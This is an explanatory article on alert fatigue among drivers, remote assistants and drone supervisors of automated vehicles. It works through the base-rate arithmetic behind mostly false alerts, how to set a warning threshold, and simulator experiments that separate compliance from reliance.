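# Alert fatigue in people who supervise automated vehicles and drones

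## What is alert fatigue, and who is watching the vehicles?

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to an automated system's alerts more slowly, less often or with less care after receiving many of them, especially false or useless ones. An alert, or alarm, is any signal from the system that a person should look, decide or act. Automated cars and drones do most of their driving or flying without help, but they need a person for situations they cannot handle, and that person usually learns of these situations from an alert.

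A supervisor might be watching six delivery drones on one screen when the tenth battery warning of the hour sounds. The first nine came from cold batteries whose voltage dipped and then recovered, and each took the supervisor twenty seconds to check. The supervisor clears the tenth without opening the drone's status page. That saves twenty seconds if the battery is sound, but if it is failing, the drone has lost time it needed to reach a landing site.

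Research on alert fatigue began in hospitals. Issitt (2024), in *Alarm Fatigue*, traces the first documented study to a 1974 report by the Emergency Care Research Institute. Operators in industrial control rooms had the same problem. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) reports that operators at a Texaco refinery faced 275 active alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, and that 87% were marked high priority, a rating that an industry guideline reserves for 5% of alarms.

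### The people and what they can do

The driver of a partly automated car sits at the wheel while the car steers and holds its speed. In many such cars the driver must keep watching the road, and can brake or steer at any moment. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires this constant supervision despite its name. Cars with a higher level of automation let the driver look away until the car signals the driver to take over.

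A safety driver has the same pedals and wheel but works for the company testing the vehicle. Safety drivers step in when the software makes a mistake and tell the engineers how it drove. CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) lists feedback on the vehicle's performance among the duties of safety drivers in Singapore, who object to the idea that they "sit there and do nothing".

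A remote assistant works away from the vehicle and answers its requests for help without driving it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company's assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle but respond when a car sends a specific request, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. About 70 assistants are on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Some remote staff can also move a car themselves. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo's personnel could move a stopped car in rare circumstances, though the company says they have never done so in US road operations.

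Vehicle software can reject a remote assistant's advice, but a careless answer can still cause harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies that the senator's office questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders don't know how many requests each person handles, which is the most basic figure for judging alert fatigue in this job.

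A remote monitor, unlike a remote assistant, continuously watches one or more vehicles. The monitor tracks their position and condition and, depending on the system, can order a stop, send help or hand over to someone who can drive remotely. Aircraft dispatchers do similar work. Waymo rejects the comparison between dispatchers and its own remote assistants because dispatchers are responsible for active flight monitoring, weather routing and mechanical oversight throughout a journey.

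Drone operators differ mainly in how much flying they still do. A drone pilot directs a single aircraft and usually has other work at the same time. In Dixon and Wickens's experiments, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, participants navigated one simulated drone through a series of mission legs while they searched for targets and monitored system parameters. A supervisor of many drones gives each one a route or a goal, lets the automation fly it, and intervenes when something goes wrong.

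These people differ in what they would notice without an alert. A driver watching the road may see a stopped lorry before the car gives an alert. A remote assistant at Waymo sees nothing until a car sends a request, and a supervisor of twenty drones cannot look at twenty battery gauges at once. A missing or unanswered alert has worse consequences when the person can see less unaided.

### What the alerts ask for

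People who supervise automated vehicles and drones receive four kinds of alert. A hazard or fault alert reports a condition outside or inside the machine, such as a pedestrian ahead or an overheating motor. A takeover request prompts a person to take control from the automation. A request for help prompts a remote assistant to answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, while the vehicle still does the driving. An attention reminder is a chime or flash that the car produces when a camera or a sensor in the steering wheel detects signs that the driver is inattentive, even if there is no hazard nearby.

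What counts as a false alert depends on the type of alert. A collision warning is false if nothing was in the way. An attention reminder is false if the driver was watching the road, which the driver can judge at once. A takeover request is harder to judge because once the driver has taken the wheel, nobody finds out whether the automation would have coped. A request for help can reflect real uncertainty in the software and still waste the assistant's time if the car would have resolved the problem a few seconds later.

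The simplest example is a fault alert, such as one that a drone's onboard system sounds when it detects a failing battery. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of telling real events from noise, sorts every moment of the flight into one of four categories.

| | The battery is failing | The battery is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The alert sounds | Hit: the supervisor can land the drone in time. If the drone is already on its landing pad with the motors off, the same correct alert is a nuisance alert, because nothing remains to be done. | False alarm: a faulty sensor gave a low reading, and the supervisor interrupts other work to check a healthy drone. |
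| The system is silent | Miss: the drone flies on, and the supervisor has no reason to look. | Correct silence: the drone flies on, and the supervisor can attend to something else. |

The nuisance alert fits awkwardly in the table because it is technically a hit. In *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) distinguish it from a false alarm, which sounds although the measured value never crossed the threshold. A nuisance alarm sounds correctly, but when no response is needed. In one of their examples, two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways briefly head towards each other. The conflict alert may sound because the software projects their current paths, although both aircraft will keep turning and stay safely apart. The handbook cites an estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route airspace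 required no intervention by the controller.

A nuisance alert and a false alarm can feel identical to an operator, since both interrupt and neither leads to anything, but they have different remedies. Better sensors reduce false alarms, although even a very good sensor can produce mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Better sensors do not prevent nuisance alerts about problems the operator has already dealt with. Preventing those requires a way to record what the operator already knows. Ruskin and colleagues note that air traffic surveillance systems gave controllers no way to signal that they were already handling a conflict.

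### What counts as alert fatigue

Hospital researchers have not agreed on a definition of alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found 27 different ways of measuring it, most of them questionnaires. Their working definition combines a cause (repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms), feelings (sensory overload and emotional strain) and a result (desensitisation or reduced responsiveness). APSF (2019), an American patient-safety foundation, defines it only by cause and behaviour, as excessive alarms leading to a longer response time or a lower response rate.

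The narrower, behavioural definition suits vehicles better because it relies on responses that a control room can log, not on guesses about the supervisor's feelings. For example, a log can show that a supervisor took twice as long over the fortieth alert as over the fourth. The definition also usefully leaves open why the response changed, since an operator may stop hearing a chime or may hear it and decide that it is probably wrong. But it has to include careless responses as well as slow or missed ones, because someone who taps "acknowledge" within a second every time, without reading the message, would score well on both speed and frequency.

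Three other conditions cause similar lapses. Sleepiness affects the whole person, but a well-rested supervisor can still ignore the tenth battery warning. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*, a study of intensive-care nurses, treats alarm fatigue and sleep quality as separate things. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare events the longer a person keeps watch, and it can occur when hardly any alerts sound. Over-trust, which researchers also call complacency, leads people to stop checking the automation because they expect it to be right.

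Over-trust and alert fatigue can be opposite failures. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), a paper on computer-security work, describes fatigued operators who ignore a display after repeated false alarms and complacent operators who approve whatever the automation proposes. The authors warn that reducing fatigue can lead to complacency. If the automation handles more cases by itself when the operator is busy, fewer alerts get through, and the operator may start approving the rest without checking them. They therefore want the system to send some cases back for human review at intervals.

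### Compliance, reliance and trust

Operators respond to both an alert system's warnings and its silence. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance is the tendency to assume that all is well when the system is silent. Alert fatigue is mainly a loss of compliance. Joachim Meyer proposed the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). A highly compliant drone supervisor drops other work and opens the battery page as soon as the warning sounds, while a highly reliant one never opens that page between warnings. The same supervisor can be both, or can stop answering warnings but still take silence as proof that the batteries are fine.

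Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, show how to put numbers on the two tendencies. Eighty students sorted simulated products into intact and faulty ones, first alone and then with a red cue ("Sort out") or a green cue ("Pass") from an imperfect aid. For each condition the researchers took the share of faulty products that a participant caught, H, and the share of intact products that the participant wrongly discarded, F. From these they calculated the participant's cut-off:

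c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. The higher c is, the more evidence the person needs before calling a product faulty. Compliance is c when the person works alone minus c under a red cue, and reliance is c under a green cue minus c when the person works alone.

Suppose that someone working alone catches 80% of the faulty products and discards 20% of the intact ones, which gives a cut-off (c) of 0. Under red cues, the person catches 90% and discards 40%, so c falls to −0.51. Under green cues, the person catches 50% and discards 5%, so c rises to 0.82. Compliance is the size of the fall, 0.51, and reliance is the size of the rise, 0.82, so the green cue affects this person's judgement more than the red one does. Both are measured as changes from working alone because an operator who would have spotted the fault anyway is not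 necessarily following the alert.

Studies of vehicles and drones also use simpler measures. Response rate is the share of alerts that a person acts on, and response time is the delay before the action. Gaze, recorded with eye trackers, can show whether a driver looked at the road or only at the dashboard. Agreement is how often the person's decision matches what the alert indicated. Any of these measures can mislead on its own. For example, a slow response can come from neglect or from an operator checking the evidence before acting.

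In many studies, people also rate their trust. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, use a common definition from Lee and See, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where that person is vulnerable. This attitude is only loosely linked to compliance and reliance, which are behaviors. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and these behaviors, and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low.

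People's trust in automation does not always match their use of it, and workload is one reason. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) describes people who reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work manually, and others who reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, particularly when they were busy. A supervisor with no time to check an alert may follow it despite doubts, and a pilot who is confident in their own flying may turn down an aid that works well. Ranes and colleagues tested 17 military aviators on simulated tasks with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how they used the automation, but they followed its prompts more often when their workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to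 rule out a modest effect of trust, and Wiczorek and Meyer found that participants who trusted their aid more also relied on it more.

A single trust score can also hide which behaviour has changed. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. The aid tended either to miss conflicts or to give false alarms, and the two kinds of error were equally noticeable. Rated trust fell by a similar amount for both, yet participants complied more with alerts from the aid that missed conflicts and relied more on the one that gave false alarms.

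## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is good?

The supervisor who cleared the tenth battery warning without looking had just checked nine batteries and found them all healthy. Even a very good detector can give nine false warnings in a row, because real faults and hazards are rare. Nearly all of its checks are of healthy batteries and clear roads, and a small error rate over that many checks can produce more false alerts than there are real events.

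### The share of alerts that are true

The share of alerts that are true, or positive predictive value (PPV), depends on three quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of checks on which a hazard is present. The hit rate, H, is the share of those hazardous checks that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe checks that trigger one anyway. True alerts therefore occur on pH of all checks and false alerts on (1 − p)F, which gives:

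PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose 1 in 1,000 checks by a car's collision-warning system involves a hazard, and the system sounds for 99% of hazards and 1% of safe checks. In 100,000 checks, it sounds for 99 of the 100 hazards and 999 of the 99,900 safe checks. The driver hears 1,098 alerts, of which 99, or about 9%, are true.

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe checks that trigger an alert, which is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. In this example, the first is 1% and the second is 91%. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully describe the system as 99% accurate even though the driver would be right to complain that its alerts are nearly always wrong.

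With the same detector, the share of true alerts falls steeply as hazards become rarer:

| Checks that involve a hazard | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Catching all 100 hazards instead of 99 would raise the share of true alerts only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To make half of the alerts true, engineers would have to cut false alerts until they were as rare as hits. This requires a false-alarm rate of pH/(1 − p), or about 0.1%, which is a tenfold improvement on an already good detector. Making nine in ten alerts true would require a rate of about 0.01%.

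Engineers can sometimes raise the base rate instead. A system that checks for a collision only when the car ahead is braking makes fewer pointless checks than one that runs all the time, but it will miss hazards that arise in other ways.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to cars when cheap, reliable radar was making collision warnings practical. They argued that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive system with few false alarms per check would give mostly false warnings. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, made the same argument about automated detectors in general, and added that a low share of true warnings is common even when the system is designed to sound only on very strong evidence.

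*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes an extreme case from airport security, a plastic-explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for luggage. The detector caught 95% of explosives and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. In normal operation, it would raise an estimated 5 million false alarms for each real bomb, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags.

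### Where to set the threshold

A detector rarely measures a hazard directly. Its software turns evidence, such as the drop in a battery's voltage, into a score and sounds an alert when the score passes a threshold. In signal detection theory, the scores of failing batteries form one bell curve and the scores of healthy batteries form another, lower on the scale. The curves overlap because a cold but healthy battery can lose as much voltage as a failing one.

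The hit rate is the share of the area under the failing-battery curve that lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the sound-battery curve. Lowering the threshold therefore increases both rates, and raising it reduces both. Only better sensors or better analysis can move the curves further apart and reduce both misses and false alarms.

The best threshold depends on how rare the hazard is and on what each outcome is worth. Swets and colleagues give a formula from 1954 for the threshold with the highest average payoff:

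S = [(1 − p) / p] × [B(correct silence) + C(false alarm)] / [B(hit) + C(miss)]

S is how many times more likely the evidence at the threshold is during a real hazard than during a safe moment. A high S means a strict threshold. The first bracket contains the odds against a hazard before any evidence comes in, which are 999 to 1 in the collision example. B stands for the benefit of each correct outcome and C for the cost of each error. The top of the fraction is what the system gains by being right when there is no hazard, and the bottom is what it gains by being right when there is one. A designer who cannot put a value on each outcome can estimate just the ratio of these two gains.

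The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* derives the same rule for medical tests by minimising the total harm from errors. A slightly lower threshold adds a few hits and a few false alarms. This is worthwhile as long as the extra hits prevent more harm than the extra false alarms cause, so the best threshold is where the two amounts are equal.

In the appendix's example, a patient loses half a year of life if a disease is missed and a twentieth of a year if the test gives a false positive. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, S is 0.9, and the best threshold catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 17% of healthy people. If only 1% have it, S rises to 9.9, and the best threshold catches 42% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, so the best policy can be to miss most cases when a condition is rare enough.

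Designers of warning systems usually believe that a miss is far worse than a false alarm, so they bring the threshold back down. The table below applies the formula to the collision-warning system, with the same detector in every row. It assumes a hazard on 1 check in 1,000 and two bell curves of equal width.

| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | S | Hazards missed per 100,000 checks | False alarms per 100,000 checks | Alerts that are true |
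|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 35 | 6 | 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3,350 | 3% |

By this formula, a designer who thinks hitting a pedestrian is at least 1,000 times worse than startling a driver would be right to accept ten false alarms for every true one. Mostly false alerts can therefore result from a deliberate choice as well as from a poor detector.

Designers often make this choice without doing the calculation. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, call this a fail-safe engineering approach. Swets and colleagues found that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified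 a high hit rate and no limit on false alarms, and that manufacturers accepted these terms.

A specification like that leaves out the disruption alarms can cause. If one aircraft circles a busy airport before landing because of a wind-shear alarm, air traffic controllers can be under extra strain for several hours. The Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because they were distracting both pilots and controllers.

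Designers may also keep a threshold after the base rate has changed. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests whose makers chose thresholds for screening donated blood. Clinics then used the same thresholds to diagnose people in groups where the number infected ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If each kind of error did the same harm in every group, the best value of S would have ranged from about 3,000 down to about 1. A hazard detector has the same problem when it moves from a test track, where engineers stage frequent emergencies, to ordinary roads, where emergencies are rarer.

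### A drone fault detector at five settings

A recent experiment with drone data shows how much the settings matter. *Federated Flight Anomaly Detection with Self-Supervised Forecasting* (Sezgin, 2026) used recordings of 47 autonomous flights by a small fixed-wing drone, totaling 81.9 minutes, from the public ALFA dataset. In 36 of the flights, the experimenters had deliberately caused a failure, 23 in the engine and the rest in the control surfaces that steer the aircraft.

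Sezgin trained a neural network on failure-free flying to predict a drone's next set of readings from the previous five seconds. The 52 readings, which included airspeed, throttle and battery state, arrived ten times a second. The software used the size of the network's prediction error as evidence of a fault, comparing each error with recent ones so that a gusty day alone would not look like a failure. Sezgin tested the system only on flights not used in training.

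The settings differed in their threshold and their persistence, which is how long the score had to stay above the threshold before an alert sounded. The threshold was either specific to each recording session or shared by all of them, and in both cases Sezgin derived it from failure-free flying. The network and its scores were the same throughout.

| Threshold | Required persistence | Failed flights detected | Median delay | False alarms per hour |
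|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session-specific | None | 87.8% | 0.44 s | 202.1 |
| Shared | None | 87.2% | 0.72 s | 66.0 |
| Session-specific | 0.3 s | 86.1% | 1.75 s | 27.0 |
| Session-specific | 0.5 s | 85.0% | 2.27 s | 18.2 |
| Shared | 1.0 s | 81.7% | 3.92 s | 7.5 |

False alarms fell by 96% between the first and last rows of the table, while detection fell by about six percentage points, or roughly two of the 36 failed flights. Switching to a shared threshold removed two-thirds of the false alarms and added less than a third of a second to the median delay. Later reductions involved larger trade-offs. Going from 18.2 to 7.5 false alarms an hour lowered detection by 3.3 percentage points and added 1.65 seconds to the delay. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel about 70 metres in the difference between the shortest and longest delays.

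Even at 7.5 false alarms an hour per drone, someone supervising six drones would get 45 an hour. At the first setting, they would get more than 1,200. Sezgin tried 56 combinations of threshold and persistence, and none brought the rate down to one an hour per drone. The lowest rate was 4.09, with more missed failures and longer delays.

The experiment also shows how an unrealistically high failure rate can make alerts look trustworthy. Three-quarters of the flights contained a failure. With a shared threshold and half a second of persistence, 85% of alerts were true and there were 8.17 false alarms an hour. If a drone in regular use failed once in 1,000 flight hours and the detector performed just as well, it would give about 8,170 false alarms for every failure, and about one alert in 10,000 would be true.

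Performance may also be worse in new conditions. When Sezgin tested this setting on recording sessions that were new to the network, detection fell from 82.8% to 71.1% and the median delay rose from 3.38 to 8.10 seconds. The usual summary of a detector's quality, which measures how well its scores separate failures from normal flight, did not fall, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would have missed the change. The data are also limited, since the false-alarm rates come from less than 40 minutes of distinct failure-free flying.

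### What the formula leaves out

The threshold formula is based on the assumption that people respond to alerts in the same way however many are false, so every hit brings its full benefit and every false alarm does the same harm. But the tenth false battery warning does more than waste twenty seconds if it leads the supervisor to ignore the eleventh, which may be real.

Getty and colleagues tested this assumption in a laboratory. Participants did a tracking task while warnings sounded. The researchers used bonuses and penalties to encourage both accurate tracking and fast responses. When most warnings were true, people responded quickly. As the share of true warnings fell, responses became a mix of fast and slow, and when it was low, most were slow. These strategies were close to the best possible under the payment scheme, so the participants who responded slowly were dividing their effort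 sensibly.

A small drop in how often people respond to alerts can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the collision example, lowering the threshold from the first row of the table to the second raises the hit rate from 94% to 99%, but the share of alerts that are true falls from 49% to 9%. If drivers depend on the alert to notice a hazard, the lower threshold prevents more collisions only if their response rate falls by less than about 5%.

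## What do false and missed alerts do to a drone operator?

The most detailed measurements of how drone operators respond to false and missed alerts come from simulator experiments that University of Illinois researchers ran for the US Army in the early 2000s. A gauge or an alert may be a drone operator's only sign of trouble. A pilot on board may hear an engine falter, but McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, point out that an operator on the ground loses such sensory cues.

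### Meyer's prediction

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance leads to the testable prediction that false alarms should lower only compliance and misses should lower only reliance.

When an alert sounds, the operator needs to know the positive predictive value, which falls as false alarms increase. While the system is silent, the operator needs to know how likely it is that all is well. This second probability is the negative predictive value (NPV), and it falls as misses increase. With the base rate p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F from the previous section:

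NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler stated the prediction that compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative predictive value.

Both error rates appear in both formulas, but their effects are almost separate when hazards are rare. In the collision-warning example, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10% cuts the share of alerts that are true from 9% to 1%. The chance that a hazard is present when a check produces no alert rises only from about 1 in 99,000 to 1 in 90,000.

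Suppose a drone's battery monitor catches every failure but also sounds an alarm for many healthy batteries that are cold. A sensible supervisor would be slow to believe the alarm but would never check the battery page between alarms, because silence has always meant a healthy battery. If the monitor instead never gives a false alarm but misses three failures in ten, the supervisor should respond to every alarm immediately and keep checking the page between alarms.

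Operators who comply less with alerts respond to faults more slowly, while those who rely less on them give less attention to their other work. Researchers can therefore measure compliance by how people respond to alerts, and reliance by where they look and how well they do their other tasks when no alert is sounding.

### An experiment with an eye tracker

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested the prediction on 39 student pilots in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). Each pilot flew one simulated drone through ten mission legs, the first for practice.

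The pilots had three jobs. The most important was to fly to a set of coordinates, circle the target there, and pan and zoom a camera to answer a question about it, such as what weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, they searched the camera image for small camouflaged targets. They also watched gauges for the health of the drone's systems. *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) describes four gauges in an earlier version of the simulator. Each had a white bar that drifted up and down, and a bar moving into a red zone meant that a system had failed.

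Each pilot faced ten failures, some during simple flying (low workload) and others while examining a target (high workload). Each failure lasted 30 seconds. If the pilot had not reported it by then, the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded.

One group of pilots watched the gauges unaided. Each of the other three groups had a different automated aid that sounded an alert when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, another gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the last gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers rated both imperfect aids as 60% reliable. They told the pilots whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which error to expect more often.

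| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| First glance at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

The results for compliance fit the prediction. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, almost as long as unaided pilots, who had no alerts. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked after 4 seconds, as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so misses did not make them slower to look when an alert sounded.

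Compared with the perfect aid, the false-alarm-prone aid delayed the first glance by 11.5 seconds and the response by about 18.5. Wickens and colleagues attribute the difference of roughly seven seconds to pilots checking the gauges to make sure that the alert was true. That estimate is unreliable because the two averages apparently describe different events. The glance times cover only failures that the aid announced, while the response times seem to include failures that it missed. The same subtraction leaves nearly 11 seconds between glance and response for the miss-prone aid, whose alerts gave pilots little reason for doubt. For unaided pilots, the average first glance even came later than the average response.

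The effect of misses on reliance also fits the prediction. Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, more than pilots with no aid and over three times as much as those with the perfect aid. This left less time for the camera image, which they looked at 45.5% of the time, compared with 58.7% for pilots with the perfect aid. During simple flying, they found 61% of the camouflaged targets, compared with 89% for unaided pilots, 82% for those with the perfect aid, and 75% for those with the false-alarm-prone aid, though with so few pilots these differences could be due to chance. Flying and reporting on the main targets hardly suffered in any group, because pilots protected their most important job at the expense of the other two.

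Under high workload, both imperfect aids were worse than having no aid. Unaided pilots caught 92% of the failures, while pilots whose aid announced most of them caught about half. One possible reason is that unaided pilots knew no alert would come, so they looked away from the camera now and then to check the gauges. Pilots with an imperfect aid may have waited for a sound that either didn't come or seemed doubtful when it did. The data cannot confirm this because the researchers reported how pilots divided their gaze only for the quiet periods.

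### Why low workload hid the harm

During simple flying, every group detected every failure. Pilots without an aid took 7.2 seconds to respond, compared with 2.2 seconds with the perfect aid, 3.0 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 3.4 with the miss-prone aid. Even the imperfect aids cut response times by more than half without reducing detection, but testing them only in simple flying would not show whether this holds in harder conditions.

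Pilots had as much reason to doubt the alerts in quiet periods as in busy ones, but in quiet periods checking was easy. The gauges were on the same screen, and pilots could glance at them at any point in the 30 seconds that a failure lasted. During target inspection, checking meant interrupting a camera search. Wickens and Dixon describe "cognitive tunneling", in which heavily loaded operators fix on one task and neglect the others for too long. In that state, it is easy to put off an alert that is probably false, and a pilot who waits 20 seconds has only 10 left to check the gauges.

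A test of an alert system therefore needs to include the operator's busiest periods. Alerts are also most valuable then, since an operator with time to spare may notice the fault unaided.

The size of the harm is uncertain. The study had 39 pilots, but judging by its statistics, the main analysis covered about 30, or seven or eight in each group. Each pilot faced only a few failures under high workload, so one or two pilots who responded unusually badly could have moved a group's detection rate by several percentage points. The difference in detection rate between the two imperfect aids, 42% against 58%, is only just statistically significant, but the difference in response time is much clearer.

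The experiment also probably did not measure fatigue. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid heard only three false alarms, and the researchers had told them to expect some. Their slow responses may have come as much from being told this as from hearing the false alarms. A supervisor who has heard hundreds of false battery warnings over several months might respond faster or slower than these pilots did, and a single session cannot show which.

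### Do false alarms also damage reliance?

Contrary to Meyer's prediction, pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, even though they had little reason to watch them while the aid was silent. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made the pilots distrust the system in general. But the aid had also missed one failure, so some extra checking was reasonable.

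Dixon and Wickens ran two experiments with a drone simulation, using 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. When the automated aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. They concluded that compliance (responding when an alert sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert) are "relatively independent".

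They later became less confident of this. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) says that, in the same data, misses affected only reliance, whereas false alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance. The measures of the other tasks had not been sensitive enough to settle the matter, so the three researchers designed an experiment with a more sensitive measure.

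Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target. The ball floated away quickly if they stopped correcting it, so attending to anything else tended to increase their tracking error. They also monitored a gauge below the ball that was deliberately hard to read. Each trial had a new safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and participants had to work out whether the needle had left it. After practice, each participant completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, with a failure in half of them.

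A synthesised voice announced failures for three of the four groups. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures and gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid announced 8 failures, missed 32 and gave no false alarms. Both aids were right on 48 of 80 trials (60%), but each made only one kind of error, so the false-alarm-prone aid was always right when it was silent and the miss-prone aid was always right when it gave an alert.

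| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were true | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silent trials that were safe | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time after a true alert | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any failure or alert | 98 or 131 | 131 or 98 | 243 | 182 |

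Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they report failures. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the person's own hit and false-alarm rates. For someone whose miss and false-alarm rates are equal, a d′ of 3.03 means being right about 94% of the time, and a d′ of 2.04 means about 85%.

Compliance again changed as Meyer predicted. Participants with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long, and they were slower and less accurate than those with no aid. Their loss of compliance in this experiment was mainly a delay in responding. They still reported a failure after 93% of true alerts, compared with 35% of false ones, so they were telling the two apart to some extent, probably by checking the gauge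 before they answered.

Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid had much higher tracking error than those with the perfect aid, which contradicts the prediction. They should have tracked equally well, because the aid never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. The difference remained in trials with no failure and no alert, so false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

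The text of the report probably swaps the tracking errors for the no-aid and perfect-aid groups. It gives 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid, but describes the perfect aid as a possible improvement, even though a higher error is worse. The main finding holds either way, because the error of 243 is far above both.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The false-alarm-prone aid gave 72 spoken alerts, compared with 40 from the perfect aid and 8 from the miss-prone one, and so many interruptions may have disrupted tracking in general. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may damage overall trust more. Finally, participants may have looked at the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alert quickly, although they responded more slowly.

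Participants in the experiment had a good reason to look in advance. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 90% of trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so they could be nearly sure that an alert was coming and would need checking. They could have looked early to prepare for it even if they trusted the aid's silence. A drone operator whose system may stay silent for an hour has much less reason to prepare this way, so the loss of reliance could be smaller in real flights.

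The miss-prone aid was also unusual because it caught only one failure in five. Participants could hardly depend on it, and they found 95% of the failures it missed. They were working mostly on their own, which may be why their accuracy was not significantly different from that of the unaided group. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. This comparison may underrate the harm from misses, because people might stop looking if an aid caught nearly every failure, and they would then overlook the few it missed.

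Wiczorek and colleagues tested the idea that false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice them more. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each image, they saw either a red cue, meaning the digit was present, or a green cue, meaning it was absent. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right, so a wrong green cue was as obvious as a wrong red one. Every image had exactly one cue, so the number of interruptions did not vary.

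The researchers varied the accuracy of one colour of cue while holding the other at 90%. Making green cues less accurate did not measurably change how participants responded to red ones. But participants stopped using the green cues, 90% of which were right, when only 75% of red cues were correct. They did use the green cues when 95% of red cues were correct. False alarms therefore reduced reliance even though they were no easier to see than misses. The researchers suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them unwilling to trust it when it raises no alarm.

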